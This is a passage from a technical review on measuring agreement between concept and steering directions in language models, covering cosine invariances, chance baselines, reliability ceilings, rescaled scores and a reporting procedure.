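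Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts and found that in LLaMA-2, the ordinary inner product, like the causal one, put most separable concepts near right angles. In Gemma-2B, the ordinary inner product didn't reflect the concepts' meaning, while the causal one still did. Plain cosines between these directions are therefore less informative in Gemma-2B than in LLaMA-2.

Right angles are weak evidence for the causal inner product. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that after whitening, joy and sadness are nearly perpendicular, as are nonsense categories made of random words. The same happens even with an untrained unembedding matrix. Whitening makes the vocabulary's vectors as close to perpendicular as possible, and most vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway. We can therefore learn little about two concepts from a low cosine after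 whitening. A high cosine is more informative, and Park and colleagues found high values between related concepts, such as English to French and French to Spanish.

A later test also gives no support to the specific matrix. *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) used it to transfer concept directions from one language to another in 17 models. Whitening did better than a plain rotation in 50.3 per cent of comparisons, and a matrix with the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors did so in 51.0 per cent. The causal inner product could still be useful for comparing directions within a model, because the test covered only transfer between languages. But applying the unembedding covariance to intermediate layers, where most concept directions come from, is an extrapolation, because Park and colleagues studied only the last step of the computation.

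### When a cosine carries no information about predictions

Nielsen and Grivas (2026) prove in *What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us* that the cosine between two unembedding vectors can change without any change in the model's probabilities. For any two different unembedding vectors, one can build another model that gives the same probabilities for every input but in which the corresponding vectors have a cosine of 1, or −1.

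The proof adds the same vector to every unembedding vector. This changes every token's score by the same amount, which cancels when the model converts scores to probabilities. An earlier working paper, *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations* (Nielsen, 2026), gives an example with (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), whose cosine is 0.8. Subtracting (0.75, 0.75) from every vector turns these two into (0.25, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.25), with a cosine of −1. Subtracting (1.25, 0.25) instead gives a cosine of 1.

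Centring the vectors first removes this ambiguity, but not the one that Park and colleagues describe. Multiplying all the centred vectors by an invertible matrix and adjusting the final activations to compensate still changes most cosines while leaving every probability the same. Even after centring, the cosine between two labels is not a reliable guide to the model's predictions. In another of Nielsen's examples, two labels with a cosine of −0.6 can share the highest probability, but two with a cosine of 0.8 never can, because a third label between them always scores higher.

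The theorem doesn't apply to agreement scores between concept directions in the residual stream. Nielsen notes that it doesn't cover cosines between a model's representations of its inputs. Adding a constant vector also doesn't change directions computed as differences, such as from "king" to "queen". Nielsen and Grivas show that the cosines between all differences of unembedding vectors determine which rankings of the labels a model can produce. In a classifier that can assign several labels at once, the cosines between the unembedding vectors themselves determine which combinations of labels are possible, so the same cosine can be informative for one type of classifier and uninformative for another.

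Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) had already shown, in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, that the cosines between learned vectors are not unique in some simple linear models, and that in others they depend on the penalty used in training.

### Which changes of basis keep a transformer's function?

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues argue in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that a measure of similarity should not change when a transformation leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Such transformations can change cosines between unembedding vectors, but not cosines in the residual stream of a standard transformer.

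We can rotate a model's residual stream and still get exactly the same output if we adjust every matrix that touches the stream, as *ARO* (2026) describes. Matrices that read from the stream first undo the rotation, and matrices that write to it apply the rotation to their output. RMSNorm, the normalisation in most current language models, divides each activation by its root mean square, which a rotation doesn't change. Its learned gains do scale coordinates differently, so *QuaRot* (2024) absorbs them into the neighbouring weight matrices before the rotation.

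Fewer changes are possible if the gains stay where they are. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) proves that, when the gains distinguish every pair of coordinates, the only rotations and reflections left are those that reorder coordinates and flip their signs. LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1). LayerNorm permits reordering the coordinates and flipping all their signs together. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that one can rewrite a LayerNorm model in RMSNorm form, which restores the freedom to rotate.

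| Place in the model | Changes that keep the function | Do they preserve cosines? |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream with RMSNorm, gains absorbed | Rotations and reflections | Yes |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm, gains separate | Reordering coordinates, flipping signs | Yes |
| Residual stream with LayerNorm | Reordering coordinates, flipping all signs together | Yes |
| Queries and keys in attention | Any invertible matrix on one, with its inverse transpose on the other | No |
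| Unembedding vectors | Adding one vector to all of them | Only between differences |
| Unembedding vectors and final activations | Any invertible matrix on one, with its inverse transpose on the other | No |

Multiplying the whole stream by a constant also preserves cosines. Stretching a single coordinate does not preserve them, but it also changes the length that RMSNorm divides by. That change differs from token to token, so no fixed adjustment of the weights can undo it. Murphy and Brostow's observation that one can undo any invertible change of basis still holds, but in a transformer this requires an extra matrix before each normalisation.

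Queries and keys are the vectors that attention compares to decide which tokens to draw on. Yao and colleagues point out that only the dot products between queries and keys matter, so the cosine between two keys depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Rotary position encoding, which most current models use, restricts the possible changes of coordinates but doesn't remove the problem. Networks without normalisation can allow similar changes in their hidden layers. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) rescaled the hidden coordinates and adjusted the final classifier to compensate. The predictions stayed identical, but the cosines between hidden activations changed substantially.

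An agreement score from the residual stream therefore does not depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. However, equal angles in different parts of the space may not be equally important to the model's computation.

### A probe that still works after the direction rotates

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, compared a change in direction with its practical effect. He trained logistic probes to tell unsafe from safe requests in four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. He then applied each probe unchanged to the developer's chat version of the base model and to a distilled version, fine-tuned on reasoning texts that the stronger DeepSeek-R1 had written. The 450 requests came from XSTest, whose safe requests deliberately contain alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?"

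In each model he also computed a safety direction, the difference between the mean activations for unsafe and safe requests. Raw cosines between models are usually meaningless, but a successor starts from its base model's weights, so it largely inherits the base model's coordinates.

| | Distilled models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation of the safety direction | 30.5° to 35.1° | 17.1° to 33.6° |
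| Change in the probe's AUC on XSTest | −0.011 to +0.010 | −0.006 to +0.027 |
| Change on OR-Bench, a separate set of requests | −0.015 to +0.042 | +0.011 to +0.053 |

AUC is the probability that an unsafe request scores higher than a safe one. It was between 0.878 and 0.931 for the base models on XSTest, so the changes are small.

To see whether the safety direction had rotated unusually far, Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a request starts with "How" or is longer than the median. These rotated by similar amounts under distillation, and the length direction rotated further than the safety direction in every family. A rotation of 30° to 35° therefore seems to be an ordinary effect of distillation and not specific to safety.

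A rotation of this size should lower the AUC only slightly, so its stability is not very surprising. As with the noisy directions discussed earlier, if both groups are round Gaussian clouds, a probe at an angle θ to the best direction keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation. A probe trained directly on the distilled Llama model reached an AUC of 0.930. At 35°, this rule predicts 0.886 for the transferred probe, and the measured value was 0.897. With a cosine of 0.3, the rule would predict 0.67, so in this simple case such directions would clearly not detect a concept equally well, and the study doesn't show that they do in general.

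The angle may also overstate the loss, though the evidence for this is weaker. On the distilled models, the transferred probes kept 88 to 98 per cent of the separation, more than the 82 to 86 per cent predicted from the angles. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation is perpendicular to the probe's weights and so can't affect the score. But the uncertainty for each model is about as large as the gap, and on the chat models the gap had no consistent sign.

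The study also shows that a raw cosine can be unstable. Tsatsos computed each rotation eight times, leaving out a different group of requests each time. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its distilled successor, the raw cosine ranged from 0.63 to 0.99. After he divided each coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model, the rescaled cosine averaged 0.820, with an interval of ±0.007. He attributes the instability to a few coordinates with very large values. The layer also varied between runs, which may account for some of the range, but the rescaled cosines came from the same layers and varied little.

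### High variance, little effect

Score correlation gives the most weight to the directions along which activations vary most. That is appropriate for comparing detectors, but the directions with the most variance need not be the ones that matter for the model's output. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (Quemy, 2026) tested this in the final layer of GPT-2 small, where two directions hold 90 per cent of the variance. Quemy pushed the activations along different directions, each time by 5 per cent of their median length, and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed.

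| Directions | Average change in predictions (KL divergence, in nats) |
|---|---|
| Eight with the highest variance | 0.12 |
| Eight random ones | 0.56 |
| Eight to which the output is most sensitive | 6.0 |

The last row is high because Quemy chose those directions for their effect, so the first two rows are a more informative comparison. Pushing along the highest-variance directions changed the predictions about a fifth as much as pushing along random ones. In this layer, two steering vectors could therefore have a score correlation near 1 because of components that barely affect the output.

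Quemy measures sensitivity with a matrix G, the average covariance of the unembedding vectors with tokens weighted by the model's predicted probabilities. A small push δ changes the predictions by about ½ δᵀGδ. Replacing Σ with G in the score correlation formula would therefore measure whether two small pushes change the predictions in the same way. Adding one vector to all the unembedding vectors leaves G unchanged, so this measure avoids the ambiguity that Nielsen and Grivas describe.

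G is harder to apply in the middle of a network because later blocks transform a push before it reaches the output. At layer 6, Quemy kept 64 directions and removed the rest. The model predicted text much better when he kept the directions with the highest variance than when he kept those that most affect the output read directly from that layer. He also built a version of G that includes the later blocks, averaged over tokens, but it ranked directions no better than variance did. The effect of a push varies too much between tokens for one matrix to summarise it.

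How well a direction's variance predicts its effect on the output also differs between models. In the final layers of Pythia-70m and Qwen2.5-0.5B, variance is spread more widely, and keeping the highest-variance directions preserved the models' predictions about as well as keeping those that most affected the output scores. Quemy reports the pushing experiment only for GPT-2 small, so each model and layer has to be tested separately.

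### What each measure can answer

| Question | Measure | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| How much of one vector lies along the other? | Cosine | The two vectors |
| Do two detectors rank texts in the same way? | Score correlation | Activations on relevant texts |
| Are two shifts alike, relative to normal variation? | Whitened cosine | A good estimate of Σ⁻¹ |
| Does a direction still separate labelled groups? | AUC on new data | Labelled texts |
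| Do two steering vectors change the output alike? | Comparison of the changes in predictions or behaviour | Runs of the model with each vector added |

The plain cosine needs no reference texts, so anyone with the same two vectors gets the same number. It is also directly relevant to steering, because steering adds the vector itself. If the cosine between u₁ and u₂ is 0.3, adding one unit of u₂ moves the activation 0.3 units along u₁ and 0.95 units at right angles to it. Most of this movement would not come from adding u₁, and it may have side effects of its own.

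Two vectors with a low cosine can still have the same effect on a particular behaviour. Suppose that, for small pushes, the behaviour depends only on movement along some direction g. Two steering vectors of equal length that each have a cosine of 0.2 with g will change the behaviour equally. If they are otherwise unrelated, the cosine between them will be only about 0.04. This may be why Nguyen and colleagues found similar effects from nearly perpendicular vectors. Such vectors could still have quite different effects on everything other than the measured behaviour.

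Functional measures can also make two directions look more alike than they are. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 kinds of object in an image model. For each object, they then trained a second probe using images that lacked the object but that the first probe had mistaken for it. The second probe still detected the object with 74 per cent accuracy on average, against 81 per cent for the first, and the mean cosine between the two was 0.62. Both presumably relied on the scenes in which the object usually appears, so their scores on ordinary photographs would probably be correlated too. Telling such directions apart requires test images that separate the object from its usual surroundings. Similarly, test texts need to separate a concept from its usual context.

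## How can cosines from different layers and models be put on one scale?

To interpret a cosine of 0.3, we need the chance baseline and the reliability ceiling from the same layer. Researchers can combine the raw cosine c, the baseline b and the ceiling r in several ways.

### From subtraction to a two-ended score

The simplest correction subtracts the baseline:

c − b

Ethayarajh subtracted a separate baseline for each layer from the cosines between words. Subtraction gives every layer the same zero point, but the maximum still depends on the baseline. Identical directions score 0.9 where the baseline is 0.1, and 0.1 where the baseline is 0.9.

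Dividing by the distance between the baseline and 1 fixes the maximum:

(c − b) / (1 − b)

Identical directions now score 1 in every layer. Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two raters agree beyond chance, has the same form. But noisy estimates cannot reach 1. With a baseline of 0.1 and a ceiling of 0.6, two methods that estimate the same direction would score only 0.56. The score is also unstable when b is close to 1. With Qwen2.5-7B's covariance-matched baseline of 0.995, raising c by 0.001 would raise the score by 0.2.

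Dividing by the ceiling instead corrects for noise:

c / r

Here r is √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two directions. This form ignores the baseline, so unrelated directions with an average cosine of 0.25 would score at least 0.25. The score can also exceed 1 if the two directions share errors.

Nguyen and colleagues apply this correction to their behavioural results. They correlated a steering vector's effect in a new setting with the effect of the vector built for that setting, measuring the two effects on separate halves of the test questions. The correlation was 0.41 across cues and 0.75 across datasets. After the correction, both correlations were consistent with 1, though the estimate for cues was imprecise. They did not compute a ceiling for the cosines between their vectors.

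The two-ended score uses both reference points:

(c − b) / (r − b)

It is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the ceiling. It also removes the effect of noise on the baseline. Suppose noise multiplies every average cosine by the same factor R, and write c\* and b\* for the values without noise. Then c = Rc\*, b = Rb\* and r = R, so

(c − b) / (r − b) = (c\* − b\*) / (1 − b\*)

The two-ended score therefore equals the value the previous formula, (c − b)/(1 − b), would give with unlimited data. This holds only if the baseline directions are as noisy as the directions under study, so researchers should compute both from the same number of texts.

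An invented example shows how much the choice of formula matters. Suppose the concept directions from two methods have a cosine of 0.30 in both model A and model B. Model A has a baseline of 0.10 and a ceiling of 0.60, and model B has a baseline of 0.25 and a ceiling of 0.95.

| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| c | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| c − b | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| (c − b) / (1 − b) | 0.22 | 0.07 |
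| c / r | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| (c − b) / (r − b) | 0.40 | 0.07 |

In model A, the agreement is 40 per cent of the way from chance to the highest value possible given the noise. In model B, it is barely above chance. Correcting only for noise would still give model B a score of 0.32, most of which comes from the chance baseline.

### Z-scores and percentiles

A z-score is the cosine minus the average chance cosine, divided by the standard deviation of the chance cosines. Like a cosine multiplied by √d, it measures how surprising the cosine is, not how strong the agreement is. Suppose the chance cosines in the invented example have a standard deviation of 0.10 in model A and 0.02 in model B. The z-scores are then 2.0 and 2.5, so model B ranks above model A despite its much lower two-ended score.

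A percentile gives the rank of the observed cosine among the chance cosines. Unlike a z-score, it is easy to interpret even if the chance distribution isn't bell-shaped, as can happen when one direction dominates the variance. But percentiles can't distinguish between observed cosines that exceed every chance cosine. If all the chance cosines are below 0.25, observed cosines of 0.3 and 0.9 have the same percentile.

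The number of chance cosines, K, also limits how small a p-value can be, because the smallest possible value is 1/(K + 1). *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026), a method for auditing steering vectors, compares a vector with three kinds of control at a significance level of 0.01. With 100 controls of each kind, the smallest p-value after correcting for three comparisons would be 3/101, or about 0.03, so no vector could pass. The paper therefore uses 320 of each kind.

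### Permutation calibration

The baseline can also be a high percentile of the chance scores instead of their average. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, use this baseline to compare whole representations. They re-examine the claim that image and language models represent the same inputs more similarly as they get larger. Part of the evidence comes from centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score that is high when inputs that are similar to each other in one model are also similar in the other.

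Like You and colleagues, they shuffle which inputs correspond, so that images no longer match their captions, and use the shuffled scores to rescale the observed score s. They pool s with the shuffled scores and set a threshold τ so that at most 5 per cent of the pooled scores exceed it. The rescaled score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ. Because this result depends on the 5 per cent cutoff, they also report the p-value, which is (1 + the number of shuffled scores at least as high as s) / (K + 1), where K is the number of shuffles (200 in their simulations).

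#### Width and depth

CKA is above zero even for unrelated representations. Gröger and colleagues show that this chance level grows roughly as d/n, where d is the width and n is the number of inputs. In their simulations with independent noise, raw scores rose with d/n while calibrated scores stayed at zero.

Width also inflates the score when the representations are related. Gröger and colleagues prove that when two representations share part of their signal and the number of inputs is fixed, CKA approaches 1 as the width grows, whatever the true similarity. Subtracting the baseline doesn't help, because the baseline also approaches 1 and the difference vanishes. But in their example, the rescaled score (s − b)/(1 − b) stays close to the true similarity if b is the average chance score, because 1 − s and 1 − b shrink at the same rate.

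Researchers often report the highest similarity over all pairs of layers, which inflates scores for deeper models because they have more pairs. In simulations with unrelated layers, the raw maximum was higher for models with 128 layers than for models with 2. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum left some inflation. Gröger and colleagues therefore repeat the whole search over layers in every shuffle.

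They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, with 1,024 images and captions. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. A different measure, the overlap between each input's nearest neighbours in the two models, kept a correlation of about 0.85. Its chance level depends on the number of neighbours, not on the width.

#### What carries over to concept directions

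Width inflates similarity measured by CKA, but this finding does not apply to cosines between concept directions. CKA compares patterns over inputs, and more coordinates per input create more chance similarity. A cosine between two directions is a sum over coordinates, so extra coordinates reduce how much cosines vary by chance, at least when the directions are spread evenly.

The shuffling also has to change, because a cosine between two directions has no matched inputs to shuffle. The concept labels can be shuffled instead. Shuffling the coordinates of one direction would be the closest counterpart, but it treats all coordinates as interchangeable, which would make the shuffled cosines far too low in a layer with dominant coordinates. Gröger and colleagues note that grouped data need restricted shuffles, so labels should be shuffled by whole topic or within contrast pairs.

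Using a percentile of the chance cosines as the baseline mixes the strength of agreement with the evidence that it isn't due to chance. Suppose a cosine is 0.30 in two layers and the chance cosines average 0 in both, with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.15. The 95th percentiles are about 0.03 and 0.25, so the calibrated scores are 0.28 and 0.07. The two directions are equally aligned in both layers, and the scores differ only because a cosine of 0.30 is more likely to occur by chance in the second.

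The average is the better baseline for measuring how strong the agreement is. It is often close to zero, but it is well above zero when unrelated directions share a component, such as the mean of the same neutral texts. The percentile is better for deciding whether there is any agreement, so it is best to report both.

### Ways to build a baseline

Luo and colleagues measured how much the choice of baseline matters, using a difference-of-means direction against sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B. They built 320 control directions with each of three methods and computed each control's cosine with the observed direction.

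| Control directions | Standard deviation of the cosine | Share with a cosine of at least 0.5 | 0.3 in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random in the full space | 0.014 | 0 per cent | 21 |
| Random within the top eight principal components | 0.338 | 8 per cent | 0.9 |
| Contrast pairs with random signs | 0.577 | 25 per cent | 0.5 |

A cosine of 0.3 with this direction would be overwhelming evidence by the first baseline and no evidence by the other two.

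#### Random directions and principal components

Fully random directions have a spread of 1/√d in every layer, so they cannot account for uneven variance.

Random directions drawn from within the top principal components take account of the dominant part of the space, but the researcher has to choose the number of components, k. If a share q of the observed direction's squared length lies within those components, the spread of the cosine is √(q/k). The value of 0.338 for k = 8 implies that q is about 0.9. With k = 100, the spread could not exceed 0.1. Because the baseline depends so much on an arbitrary choice, the researcher needs to justify the value of k or report results for several values.

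#### Random sign flips

For the last of the three controls, Luo and colleagues flipped the sign of each pair's difference with probability one half and then averaged the differences. This keeps the texts, activations and estimator the same but should cancel the concept. The resulting directions were strongly aligned with the original one, although they had expected this control to be the strictest.

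To see why, let d₁, …, dₙ be the differences between the members of each pair, and let u be the direction of their average. After random flips, the part of the average along u has a typical size of rms(dᵢ · u)/√n, where rms is the root mean square. The length of the whole average is about rms(‖dᵢ‖)/√n. The factor √n cancels in the cosine, which leaves

standard deviation of the cosine ≈ A = rms(dᵢ · u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

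Flipping the signs makes the concept's contribution small, but the noise shrinks at the same rate and a cosine does not depend on length, so adding more pairs does not help. In this layer, A was 0.606, close to the measured spread of 0.577.

The problem is worst for concepts whose pairs differ most consistently. If every pair differed by exactly the same vector, each flipped average would be a multiple of that vector, and every cosine would be 1 or −1. Luo and colleagues simulated flips for 21 combinations of layer and data, using three sets of contrast pairs and two Qwen models. The spread ranged from 0.44 to 0.92, and its correlation with A was 0.979. Both models are from the same family, so other families could differ.

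For an agreement score, the relevant chance cosine is the one between two separately flipped directions. Its spread is smaller, but still at least 0.577², or 0.33, in this layer. Subtracting the average difference from every pair before flipping the signs could reduce the spread, because the flipped directions would then contain only the variation between pairs, without the concept itself.

Sign flips still give a correct p-value if the order within each pair is arbitrary when there is no effect, and Luo and colleagues do not conclude that the method is invalid. But the controls include near-copies of the direction under test, which makes it hard to show that the direction is special. In their steering test, the original direction failed the comparison because 4 of the 320 flipped directions had a larger effect. All four had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with the original. Luo and colleagues recommend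 reporting A and the full distribution of the cosines, which can both be computed from stored activations.

The control directions also show that a direction's effect is not proportional to its cosine with the original. Luo and colleagues scaled every direction so that it changed the model's predictions on neutral prompts by about the same amount. Directions with a cosine of about 0.30 with the original had 73 per cent of its effect on average, and those near 0 had 29 per cent. These figures come from one behaviour in one layer, and the three types of control differ in more than their cosines. Even so, a rescaled score of 0.4 does not imply 40 per cent of the effect.

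#### Shuffled labels

Another option is to shuffle the labels across all texts and recompute both directions. Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) use this kind of test for embeddings of sentences, words and users in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*. They predict each embedding from a list of attributes, such as the concepts in a sentence, and take the cosine between the prediction and the real embedding. They then shuffle which attributes go with which embedding and repeat the calculation. The shuffle preserves the attributes and the embeddings and breaks only the link between them.

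For concept directions, shuffling labels has a milder form of the problem that sign flips have. If the two groups are far apart, the pooled activations vary a lot along the concept direction. A random split rarely balances the groups exactly, so the resulting direction tends to lie partly along the concept direction. Subtracting each group's mean before shuffling prevents this.

Shuffling the labels also tests a rather weak hypothesis, that the labels are unrelated to the activations. Real labels nearly always correlate with something in the activations, such as text length or style. Two methods could easily pass the test by agreeing on a direction for text length.

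#### Unrelated concepts

Directions for other concepts are the most realistic baseline, because they can share the same text format, neutral examples and estimator. When two methods are compared, the baseline is the cosine between one concept's difference of means and another concept's probe direction, computed for many pairs of concepts.

The baseline depends strongly on how the directions are estimated. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes for six properties in each of five models. Over the 15 pairs of properties, the absolute cosine between probe directions averaged less than 0.06 in every model, and the largest value was 0.25. The differences of means for the same properties were much more alike. Their first principal component held 68 to 97 per cent of the variance, which the paper attributes to a common signal that the prompt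 had been modified. A baseline from the probes would therefore be much too low for comparing two differences of means.

The paper interprets the low cosines as evidence that the six properties are independent. Noise in the probe weights could also have lowered them, and so could the choice of layer, because the paper uses each probe's best layer and those layers may differ.

Six concepts are also too few for a reliable baseline. The 15 pairs reuse the same six directions, so one unusual direction affects five pairs. A larger collection, like the 1,036 contrasts of Scherbakov and colleagues, would be much better. The researcher would still have to decide which concepts are unrelated. Including related ones would raise the baseline and hide real agreement.

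| Baseline | What it preserves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | Width | Ignores uneven variance |
| Top principal components | The dominant part of the space | Depends on the number of components |
| Sign flips | Texts, pairs and estimator | Keeps much of the concept |
| Shuffled labels | Texts and estimator | Tests only whether the labels matter at all |
| Unrelated concepts | Text format, estimator and shared components | Needs many concepts and a judgement about which are unrelated |

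For most agreement scores, unrelated concepts should supply the main baseline, with shuffled labels as a check that needs no further texts.

### How uncertainty carries through

The baseline and the ceiling are estimates too, and their errors affect the two-ended score. Write S for the score and SE for a standard error. If the three errors are independent and small,

SE(S) ≈ √(SE(c)² + (1 − S)² SE(b)² + S² SE(r)²) / (r − b)

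An error in the baseline therefore matters most when the score is low, and an error in the ceiling matters most when the score is high. In the invented example, changing model B's baseline from 0.25 to 0.20 nearly doubles its score, from 0.07 to 0.13. Changing its ceiling from 0.95 to 0.90 raises the score by less than 0.01.

The next table gives 95 per cent intervals for both models, first with a standard error of 0.03 for each of the three inputs and then with 0.08.

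| Standard error of each input | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.25 to 0.55 | −0.04 to 0.19 |
| 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.79 | −0.23 to 0.38 |

In the first row, the difference between the models is 3.5 times its standard error, so model A clearly shows more agreement. In the second row, the difference is only 1.3 times its standard error, which is too small to show that the models differ.

The score becomes unusable when the ceiling is close to the baseline. Suppose c is 0.30, b is 0.25 and r is 0.35, again with standard errors of 0.03. The score is 0.5, but the exact 95 per cent interval (from Fieller's method for ratios) runs from −0.8 to 1.8. If r − b is less than about twice its standard error, the interval isn't finite. A reasonable rule is to report the two-ended score only when r − b is at least four times its standard error. Otherwise it is better to report c, b and r separately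 and say that the data are insufficient to answer the question.

Ceilings can be very uncertain in practice. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* estimates intervals for the cosine, the ceiling and the gap between them by removing one of the 15 topics at a time, recomputing all three values and measuring how much they vary. For Yoruba messages and their back-translations, one model had a ceiling of 0.46 with an interval from 0 to 1. Any score based on that ceiling would be meaningless. In a clearer case, the cosine between native and machine-translated messages was 0.16 and the ceiling was 0.57. The gap of 0.41 had an interval from 0.22 to 0.61, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the low cosine.

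Recomputing c, b and r together is better than combining separate intervals for them, because they often come from the same texts and their errors are correlated. The resulting intervals assume a fixed layer, so if the researcher chose the layer from the same data, each recalculation should repeat that choice.

Random splits can make a ceiling look more certain than it is. Varshney splits the same prompts 200 times, but the splits share data, so they are not independent measurements. He therefore uses the spread over the splits as his margin, rather than the much smaller standard error of their average. With 89 prompts per group, the smallest drop in the cosine his test could detect was about 0.01. For a cosine within that margin of the ceiling, he recommends reporting "no detected movement" instead of claiming that the direction stayed the same.

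### A reporting procedure

The following order puts the facts needed to interpret a cosine before the cosine itself.

1. Give the number of examples per class for each method. If the texts come in pairs, topics or speakers, give the number of those as well, because it may be the effective sample size.
2. Give the model's width. Varshney asks for at least the sample size and the width beside every similarity between estimated directions.
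3. Give the effective dimension of the layer, with the tokens and the number of texts used to measure it.
4. State the rule for choosing the layer and which data it used. A plot of the cosine at every layer is better still.
5. State whether the coordinates are raw, standardised or whitened, and convert both directions to the same ones.
6. State the sign convention. Bajwa and Poesio point all five of their directions toward the behaviour in question, so a negative cosine means that two methods disagree.
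7. Report the raw cosine, preferably with the two methods fitted on separate halves of the texts.
8. Report the baseline, including how many directions it uses, their average cosine and the 95th percentile.
9. Report the ceiling for each method, computed in the same model and layer. If a direction is an average over several training runs, as one of Bajwa and Poesio's is, the ceiling needs the same averaging.
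10. Report the rescaled score with an interval, or explain why the ceiling is too close to the baseline.

Using absolute rather than signed cosines can change the conclusion of a comparison. In Gemma-3 4B, Nguyen and colleagues found a cosine of −0.84 between the contrastive vectors for two of their cues, one with grading code and one with leaked information. The absolute value would suggest strong agreement, although the vectors point in nearly opposite directions.

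#### The three published cosines

Nguyen and colleagues report that the cosine between contrastive and synthetic vectors is 0.80 in Gemma-3 12B, 0.26 in Gemma-3 4B and −0.01 in Qwen-3.5 9B. The table lists what they report about these values and what else a reader would need to compare them.

| Item | Reported | Still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Examples per class | 171 and 112 responses for the contrastive vector in Gemma-3 12B, and about 260 to 290 templates per side for the synthetic vectors | Response counts for this cue in the two smaller models |
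| Width | 2,560 to 4,096 | Nothing |
| Effective dimension | Not reported | Its value at layers 15, 3 and 9 |
| Layer rule | The layer where a probe did best on the test questions | The cosine at every layer |
| Coordinates | The residual stream, averaged over the response for the contrastive vector | The cosine after standardisation |
| Sign convention | Both vectors run from ignoring the cue to acknowledging it | Nothing |
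| Baseline | A standard deviation of 0.016 to 0.020 for random directions | Cosines between contrastive and synthetic vectors for unrelated properties |
| Ceiling | Not reported | The cosine between vectors from separate halves of the questions, for each method |
| Rescaled score | Not reported | A score and interval for each model |

The missing numbers matter more for some of the three cosines than for others. The 0.80 would stay high under most assumptions, and only a very high baseline would change that conclusion. Its two-ended score is 0.89 with a baseline of 0 and a ceiling of 0.90, and 0.73 with a baseline of 0.40 and a ceiling of 0.95.

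How to interpret Gemma-3 4B's 0.26 depends on the baseline and ceiling. Its score would be 0.87 with a baseline of 0 and a ceiling of 0.30, which would put it level with the larger model, but only 0.09 with a baseline of 0.20 and a ceiling of 0.90.

The cosine of −0.01 gives a score of about zero if the baseline is zero, but the meaning of that score depends on the ceiling. A ceiling of 0.90 would show that the two constructions find different directions in Qwen-3.5 9B, while a ceiling of 0.05 would show only that at least one vector is mostly noise. Nguyen and colleagues could measure the ceilings by splitting the training questions in half and building both vectors on each half, which requires no new responses.

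## Can patterns of agreement be compared across models when single values cannot?

Many published cosines come without a baseline or a ceiling. Instead of judging each value, we can compute cosines among many concepts inside each model and compare the patterns. For example, if honesty is closer to loyalty than to courage in one model, we can check whether the same is true in another.

### Correlating two tables of cosines

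In each of two models, we compute directions for the same n concepts at one layer, then the cosine between every pair of directions. This gives each model a table with n(n − 1)/2 different cosines, or 210 for 21 concepts. We then correlate the entries of one table with the matching entries of the other. Pearson's correlation uses the cosines themselves, and Spearman's uses only their ranks. The procedure comes from neuroscience, where it is called representational similarity analysis.

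As with agreement scores, the models can have different widths and coordinate systems. But the correlation does not measure how large the cosines are. If every cosine c in model A becomes 0.5 + 0.5c in model B, the correlation between the two sets of cosines is still 1.

| Pair of concepts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.20 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

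The correlation is exactly 1, although 0.3 has become 0.65 and the unrelated concepts in the second row now have a cosine of 0.5. A single shared component can cause this. If model A's directions all have length 1, adding the same length-1 vector, perpendicular to all of them, to each direction changes every cosine this way. Subtracting the mean of the same neutral texts from every concept can have a similar effect.

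Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, proves that subtracting a constant from every entry in a table and dividing by a positive constant does not change the table's correlation with another table. Spearman's correlation stays the same because the entries keep their order. Pearson's stays the same because the covariance and the product of the standard deviations change by the same factor. The two-ended score (c − b)/(r − b) therefore leaves the correlation unchanged if a layer has one baseline b and one ceiling r for all its entries. Dividing each cosine by a ceiling for its own two directions changes the correlation, and is worth doing when some concepts are much noisier than others.

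Fitting a line from one table to the other and computing the root-mean-square difference between their entries can show what the correlation misses. In the example, the slope and intercept are both 0.5, and the root-mean-square difference is 0.43.

We can try the method on Nguyen and colleagues' four steering vectors for faithful reasoning, which give six pairwise cosines per model. Between Gemma-3 4B and Gemma-3 12B, the six values have a Pearson correlation of 0.83, even though the cosine between the contrastive and synthetic vectors is much lower in the smaller model. This correlation is very weak evidence of a common pattern, because eight of the 24 ways to relabel the four vectors in one model give a correlation about as high or higher.

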